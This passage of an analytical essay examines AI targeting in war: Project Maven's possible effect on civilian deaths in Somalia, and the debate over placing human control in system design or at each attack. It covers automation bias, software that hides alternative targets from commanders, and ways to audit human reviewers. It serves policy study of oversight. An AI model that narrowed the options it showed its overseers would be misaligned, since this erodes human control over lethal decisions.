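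If Shabibi's account is right, Maven did what its developers wanted and found a vehicle that people had overlooked. A test of vehicle detection would count this as a success for the software and a false negative for the human observers. Detecting the vehicle did not establish whether the people inside were a threat, which the commander had to judge during a raid.

The software still affected the outcome, because the vehicle would probably have driven on if no one had seen it. Finding more vehicles gives commanders more chances to mistake a civilian for an enemy, even if their error rate stays the same. Commanders wanted the software because it might also help them find real attackers on their way to the compound. To judge whether Maven made such raids safer or more dangerous overall, we would need to know how often it led to mistakes about civilians and how often it helped find attackers.

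### Somalia before and after Maven

Shabibi also examines what happened to civilian harm when Maven reached Somalia, where US forces were fighting the Islamist group al-Shabaab. Manson reports that Maven arrived at Baledogle airbase in December 2017. Developers had first trained its models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia. Colin Carroll, who led the work of integrating Maven into military operations, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than America's better-known wars.

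The Intercept published a version of the study in November 2026 as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. The article compares Airwars' records for the two years before Maven arrived with the two years after. The first three rows below come from a summary of that article, Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). The last row is simple division.

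| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reports of civilians killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 came from the rise in that rate.

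The change in harm per strike is also uncertain. About 9 of 64 strikes (one in seven) harmed civilians in the earlier period, compared with about 31 of 153 (one in five) in the later one. That is a rise of about 6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 11 if we treat the strikes as independent. Chance alone could explain the difference, but the data fit a much larger rise equally well.

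Airwars works from incomplete information. It uses official statements, local and international news, photographs, videos and social media, according to The Intercept (2020). Its researchers can miss deaths where few people can report them, and can record claims that turn out to be wrong. The US military has long disputed its figures. Airwars said in 2020 that the true number of civilian deaths in Somalia might be as much as 6,800 per cent higher than the military's count.

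Data collection also changed during the study. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* says that much of the information on strikes before 2019 originally came from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism. The second period runs to December 2019, so some of the apparent rise could come from a change in who looked for harm and how.

The same Airwars page gives a minimum of 91 civilian deaths from declared or likely US actions since 2007, but the study's two periods alone add up to 104. The study's total is most likely higher because it includes all alleged US strikes, some of which have weaker evidence of American involvement. This could distort the comparison if the share of doubtful cases changed after Maven was introduced.

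### Looser rules for strikes

The strongest rival explanation is that the United States changed its rules. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Commanders had previously needed near certainty that the target was present and that the strike would not harm civilians. The administration loosened that standard and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The military also came to rely more on private contractors. Shabibi acknowledges all these changes.

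The timing suggests that the rules had a large effect. The War Horse, also using Airwars data, reports 19 strikes in 2016. If that count is comparable with the study's, about 45 of the 64 earlier strikes took place in 2017 or the last weeks of 2015. The yearly number of strikes would then have more than doubled before Maven was in use. It rose again afterwards, to an average of about 77 a year, but that could be because of Maven, the new rules now being in force all year, or both.

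The later record in Somalia also follows changes of president more closely than the spread of AI. The Nation's *Trump's Killing Spree in Somalia* counts 48 strikes in Barack Obama's eight years, 219 in Trump's first four and 51 in Joe Biden's four. Strikes fell by about three-quarters under Biden, even though the military kept expanding Maven. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* describes an investigation, backed by Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism, that reviewed 884 air operations across the four countries and also linked civilian casualties to the rules for authorising strikes.

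Maven may still have contributed. Its goals included finding more targets and speeding up strikes, which fits the increase, and software that finds targets quickly is more useful to commanders who are allowed to attack more of them. Looser rules and faster targeting could each have increased the other's effect. If so, the extra deaths can't be divided neatly between them.

The study also cannot show that Maven's recognition errors killed civilians. Manson reports that the first models' detection accuracy was below 30 per cent, and sometimes below 10 per cent, in new terrain with uncertain conditions. Models trained on Somali footage may have been more accurate in Somalia. This early version was also very different from today's platform. Google, the original technology partner, pulled out in 2018, and Palantir then replaced it.

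Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence for advocates' claims that AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That conclusion is reasonable, and it puts the burden of proof on people who promise greater precision. But his data can't show that AI increased harm either. He writes that because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, establishing its role in enough cases is "nigh impossible". In response to the study, a Palantir spokesperson said Maven's technology was "critical" to protecting civilians in war, but the published reply gives no casualty figures to support this.

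The military can sometimes say whether it used AI in a particular strike. When Airwars and The Independent asked about a February 2024 strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a Central Command spokesperson said that an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". If similar information exists for the strikes in Somalia, researchers could compare strikes made under the same rules with and without Maven.

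The US military now releases less information about its campaign in Somalia. DeCamp (2026), in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*, writes that US Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025. By the end of November 2026, the command had announced at least 104 strikes in Somalia that year.

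## Whether human judgement belongs in design or at the moment of attack

People could have prevented the Minab strike by correcting the database years earlier or by rechecking the site hours before. Writers on military AI disagree about which kind of safeguard an army should mainly rely on. Some want people to exercise control when they design a system and set its rules, and others want a person to approve each attack.

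### The case for control in design

Michael Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, argues for design in an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute. In his main example, intelligence has linked a threat to a white van, and soldiers then see a white van that may or may not be the right one. His argument has three premises:

1. An operator under extreme time pressure has no more information than the system and less capacity to process it.
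2. If cues such as the van's timing and movements are regular enough to guide a person's judgment, developers can in principle build them into a model.
3. How to balance missed threats against harm to civilians is a policy question, and the answer shouldn't vary with whoever is on duty.

He concludes that people should set this balance in advance, and that operators should then watch for signs that the whole system is failing instead of second-guessing individual targets.

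Santoro has a point if the first premise holds and the machine is more accurate than the operator. But operators can sometimes get more information. Suppose, with invented figures, that one white van in 100 carries a bomb, and that the system picks out a van whose movements are 20 times as common among bombers as among other drivers. The chance that this van carries a bomb is about 17 per cent. The operator phones a contact nearby, who says that a clinic's van takes that route every morning. If such a report is ten times as likely when the van is harmless as when it carries a bomb, the chance falls to about 2 per cent.

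The second premise depends heavily on the words "in principle". Developers can include the clinic's timetable only if they know about it and somebody keeps it up to date.

Santoro anticipates the objection that combat is too varied for any training set. He asks why one stressed operator would do better in a situation where a model trained on extensive data fails. The operator may well be no better at identifying the van, but can still decide to wait or ask somebody. Software can also hold back if it detects that the situation is unfamiliar, but Young's work on uncertainty suggests that it often won't detect this.

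The third premise is the strongest. A fixed balance would have stopped officers from lowering Lavender's threshold on days when they ran short of targets. However, the right threshold rises with the number of civilians nearby. Designers can write that rule in advance, but somebody still has to find out how many civilians are nearby on the day of the attack.

Monitoring for system-wide failure also has drawbacks. Suppose a weapon normally attacks the wrong target 2 per cent of the time, and a fault raises this to 10 per cent. An operator who switches it off after the third mistake would do so after about 30 attacks on average. Under the same rule, the operator would switch off a weapon without the fault about once every 150 attacks. The rule also works only if the operator quickly learns what each attack hit, which is rare in war.

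*The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives a good example of design working better than last-second control. US Navy F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch, because the flight computer sets the angle of the aircraft more reliably than they can and manual corrections make a crash more likely. The pilot remains responsible and watches the launch closely. But one catapult launch is much like the next, the Navy knows within seconds whether it worked, and no enemy is trying to fool the computer. Few of these conditions hold when software identifies a militant in a city.

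Control in design also depends on designers carrying it out. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office published a survey of ten officials who were building AI weapons and tools for the Pentagon. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's tenets for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects, some of those surveyed were at an early stage, and the survey did not measure errors. Still, an army that relies mainly on design as a safeguard would need enough staff to support it, and the office that helps teach the tenets had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February.

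### When approval can't keep up

Hill and Gerras, both professors at the US Army War College, argue against human approval because they expect sensors and drones to require decisions faster than people can make them. Their essay, *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*, is named after a sitcom scene in which two workers hide chocolates in their clothes because the conveyor belt moves too fast for them to wrap every piece. Hill and Gerras predict that officers who cannot keep up will approve targets in batches, accept whatever the AI recommends, or change its settings without permission. They expect the army to still claim that it has a human in the loop, even though the machine will be making most of the decisions.

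Human review at the moment of attack can fall behind the software. A reviewer who needs three minutes per target can check 20 an hour. If the software sends 30 an hour, 60 targets will be waiting after six hours. Checking those would take three hours, and some of the targets will have moved. The reviewer can keep up only by cutting each check to two minutes. A batch of targets can also be less reliable than it looks. If each of 50 targets has a 98 per cent chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all 50 are right is only 36 per cent.

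Hill and Gerras offer no measurements, and their main military evidence is what Israeli officers said about Lavender. That example also undermines their premise that decision-makers can't slow the rate at which targets reach them. The enemy sets the pace in missile defence, but in Gaza the Israeli military's own software produced the names, and its commanders decided how many to attack. The argument is therefore strong for intercepting missiles and much weaker for planned strikes, where a commander can approve fewer.

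### Cheaper predictions and scarcer judgment

Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay reach almost the opposite conclusion in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), an article in the journal International Security. They argue from economics that as machine learning makes predictions easier to produce, the other things a decision needs become more valuable, much as cheap printers increase the demand for ink. Those other things are good data and a judgment about which outcomes matter. People provide the judgment and much of the data, so Goldfarb and Lindsay expect people to matter more in war as AI spreads.

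The economic reasoning is sound, but an army may not add human judgement just because it has become more valuable. Lavender increased the need for vetting by generating many potential targets, but the Israeli military relaxed its checks instead. The Pentagon also cut staff who worked on reducing civilian harm while expanding Maven.

The argument also doesn't settle whether people should be involved in design or at the moment of attack. Officials can make some judgments years in advance, such as that one wrongful attack is as bad as 99 missed combatants. But somebody may still need to supply data on the day, for example by checking whether a building is still a barracks.

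### What designers can't foresee

The argument for having a person approve each attack is that designers can't foresee every situation, a wrongful attack is irreversible, and someone present at the moment of attack may notice what the designers missed.

In *The Triage Trap*, Eli Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, recalls a training exercise that supports the claim about noticing. AI was watching hotel cameras for members of the opposing team. One of them left by a side exit with a lowered head and a simple disguise, and the software gave that camera a low priority. When another sensor later suggested that the person had gone, an analyst rewound the footage and recognised their uneven walk. But the analyst had a second source and time to look again. Without these, someone watching the same feeds might also have missed the disguised person.

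So the designers' ignorance doesn't mean that an operator will know better. The crew of the Vincennes misread a situation their training had not prepared them for. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

An army can also reduce the number of unforeseen situations by limiting where and for how long a weapon operates. Suppose civilians enter an area at random, on average once every 20 hours. The chance that some arrive while a weapon searches the area is about 1 per cent for a 15-minute search and 39 per cent for a ten-hour search. Someone who approves the ten-hour search before it starts can't see civilians who arrive in the sixth hour. In its 2021 position on autonomous weapons, the ICRC recommended banning those whose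 effects users can't sufficiently predict and those that target people. For the rest, it recommended human supervision and limits on duration, area and targets.

### Options the commander never sees

Talbert mainly argues that approval comes too late if software has already narrowed the choice. If the software shows one "best" target and drops the rest, the commander can approve or reject it but can't compare it with anything. Talbert calls this the triage trap and distinguishes it from automation bias, in which the commander sees the alternatives but gives too much weight to the machine's recommendation. Training commanders to be more sceptical may reduce automation bias, but they still won't see options that the software has removed.

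For example, suppose an army wants to stop a convoy. Software scores bombing a bridge beside a market at 90 and bombing an empty stretch of road at 88, and displays only the bridge. The bridge is a genuine military target, so a reviewer looking for false positives would approve it. A commander who saw both options would probably choose the road. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires an attacker who can choose between targets of similar military value to pick the one likely to endanger civilians least.

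Human staff have always filtered options too, and no commander could read the 6,000 solutions that some of the Air Force's experimental tools produced. The practical issue is what commanders must still be shown. Talbert wants military doctrine to specify when software must show alternative targets, competing explanations or its own uncertainty, even if this slows the decision. The proposal is sensible but untested. An experiment could give commanders the same cases with either one option or three, and compare their errors and the civilian harm their decisions would have caused.

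### Who chooses the system

In *Neither Pandora’s box nor a panacea*, Schneider is more worried about the officials who choose the suppliers, systems and tasks. She runs a wargaming programme at the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford. She argues that people tend to overestimate new technology, especially when they know little about the task or want a way out of a bad situation. AI systems add to the problem by understating their uncertainty. Officials may therefore give AI jobs it can't do reliably.

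Her best evidence is a wargame in which players on the brink of nuclear war received a new cyber weapon for attacking the enemy's nuclear command system. They were told that the extent and duration of its effects were unclear, but many ignored this uncertainty and used it, especially those who knew least about nuclear strategy. This shows how people can misjudge a new weapon under pressure, but it is only indirect evidence about AI in targeting because the game tested neither AI nor target identification.

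If Schneider is right, moving control into design carries a risk that Santoro doesn't discuss, which is that one bad decision can affect every unit. Suppose 100 units each choose their own threshold, with an independent 10 per cent chance of choosing badly. On average, ten will choose badly. If one official with the same chance of error chooses for all of them, there is a 10 per cent chance that all 100 thresholds are bad, and otherwise all are sound. A central mistake is easier to correct once somebody finds it, but an overconfident official is less likely to look for it.

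### Reasons that don't depend on accuracy

Some people would want a person to decide on each attack even if this led to more mistakes, partly because that person can be held responsible. If a commander orders the bombing of a building that turns out to be a school, a court can ask what the commander knew. Santoro replies that military law already separates honest mistakes from negligence and deliberate wrongdoing, and could apply the same distinctions to engineers, buyers and testers. An engineer who ignored a known fault would bear more responsibility than one who followed procedure in good faith. This answer is reasonable in principle, but when many people are involved, each can blame someone else.

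Approval at the last moment can also put responsibility on the wrong person. A Pentagon official told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that responsibility for lawful use rests with the operator and the chain of command, not the software. But it would be unfair to put most of the blame on an operator who has 20 seconds and no access to the evidence, when commanders made the error almost impossible to catch.

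Another reason is dignity. On this view, nobody should be killed unless another person has considered whether to kill them, so someone killed by a machine alone is wronged even if they were the right target. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand told NOTUS that "lethal decisions require a conscience, not just an algorithm". Error rates can't refute this view, but following it could lead to more deaths. If a machine alone would kill 20 civilians by mistake and human approval raised that to 25, a defender of approval would have to think it worth five more deaths, and an opponent could reply that those five people also had dignity.

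Respecting dignity also takes more than a signature, because someone who only glances at a name and a score has hardly considered the person targeted. Software might make that consideration less likely. Hill and Gerras cite research by Shane Schweitzer and others in which people judged job applicants less capable of complex thoughts and emotions when told that an algorithm, rather than a human analyst, had selected them. Nobody has shown that this happens with military targets, but it would be worth testing.

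People can also refuse orders to attack. Schneider warns that authoritarian rulers who distrust their officers may prefer AI that obeys them and feels no empathy or horror. A soldier who won't fire on a crowd limits what such a ruler can do, regardless of how accurately that soldier identifies targets.

### What the rules require

The main US rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The 2023 version, the latest before an update that President Trump ordered in June 2026, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each attack. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive is unclear about what level is appropriate and who decides.

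According to Lawfare, the directive neither bans nor permits any particular type of weapon, although many people also think it bans some. It only determines which weapons need extra review. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. They must review a weapon again if its algorithms, targets or operating environment change substantially. Supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against urgent attacks don't need this review if they fire only at equipment, such as incoming missiles.

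Most of the directive's detailed requirements apply to design. Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts. If the weapon can't finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or request the operator's input. Trained operators must have clear feedback and a clear way to switch functions off. A Pentagon official told NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop", but the 2023 text contains no such rule. A target list can be as deadly as a missile, but the directive excludes systems that aren't weapons, so it probably doesn't apply to much of what Maven does.

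The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the early September deadline. The targeting doctrine it revised in April suggests how its policy may be changing. According to NDTV, the doctrine warns that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas, but adds that the speed of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

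The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. The Council on Foreign Relations, introducing an assessment by its fellows Nguyen and Horowitz, writes that many see this as a response to the Pentagon's legal fight with Anthropic, the company that makes the language model Claude. By the start of October a US appeals court had upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company, according to a headline published alongside C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). There is a good democratic argument for leaving such decisions to the government. But a developer may know a model's faults better than its customer does, and refusing to supply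 the model for a particular task can be a useful control in design.

Congress may add more specific rules. According to NOTUS, the Senate's defence bill would forbid the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but doesn't specify what that would involve. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* lists more concrete requirements for autonomous weapons. Operators would need to be able to supervise the weapon, intervene and take manual control, and the system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets.

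In 2023, the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, a set of non-binding commitments. A group of government experts at the United Nations has been negotiating a text on autonomous weapons. Kahn notes that both documents refer to automation bias. These references are a useful acknowledgement that a person's presence isn't enough, but neither document sets a numerical standard for armies, such as a minimum time per target or a maximum error rate.

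### Organising the review

If an army keeps a human reviewer, the best-supported way to organise the work is to give the reviewer a source of information that the software didn't use. The algebra of shared mistakes supports this, and so do cases such as the school at Minab, which Reuters found in a business listing. The evidence is indirect, because none of the military experiments compared reviewers with and without an independent source.

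Talbert proposes that one person should find targets and another authorise the attack. This won't help much if both read the same file. He also suggests showing reviewers the AI's recommendation but hiding its confidence score until they have recorded a judgment. Hiding the recommendation as well would probably be better, since Penquitt and colleagues found that merely suggesting a label can influence people's answers. In an urgent case there may be no time for this, and Talbert accepts that some safeguards can't be kept in missile defence.

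Talbert also proposes that whoever authorises a strike should state in one sentence why the target meets the criteria at that moment. The sentence should contain something a colleague can check, such as "two vehicles seen loading rockets at 14:10", but people in a hurry will soon learn to paste in a stock phrase. Talbert admits that the rule could become a formality if commanders reward only speed. He also wants questioning a target to be as easy as approving it, because people will tend to approve if approval takes one click and a challenge takes five.

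An army could test whether reviewers are paying attention by planting errors among the real targets. Airports similarly insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage. If 20 reviewers each saw one planted error a day, the army would have 200 results in ten days. If they caught 120, it could estimate that they catch about 60 per cent of such errors, give or take 7 points. Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert when real ones are rare.

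The estimate would be too high if the planted errors were easier to spot than real ones. Reviewers might catch a planted error such as a bus labelled as a tank, but miss a real one such as an old database entry. They might also become too suspicious and reject more valid targets. The software would need to reliably block attacks on anything planted. No published trial has tested the method on military targeting, so an army should try it in exercises first.

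A limit on the number of targets per reviewer would tie the pace of a campaign to the staff available to check them. If every target needed at least 30 minutes of review, one person could check 16 in an eight-hour shift. An army that wanted to attack 1,000 targets in a day would need 63 reviewers, and with only ten it could attack 160. The right limit is unknown because no study has measured how many more errors a targeting reviewer catches in 30 minutes than in three. Extra time is also of little use if the reviewer has no other information to consult.

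Human review lowers the error rate only if more than half of the reviewers' overrides are right, which the army could check by auditing them. If they aren't, the army should change how the reviewers work or give them better information. Staff would need to keep watching some of the rejected targets, because without a strike there is no wreckage to inspect. They would also need to check a random sample of approvals for mistakes that reviewers missed. The Senate panel's proposed records would cover the machine's part in these decisions, but the requirements that Arms Control Today lists don't include what the human reviewer decided or why.
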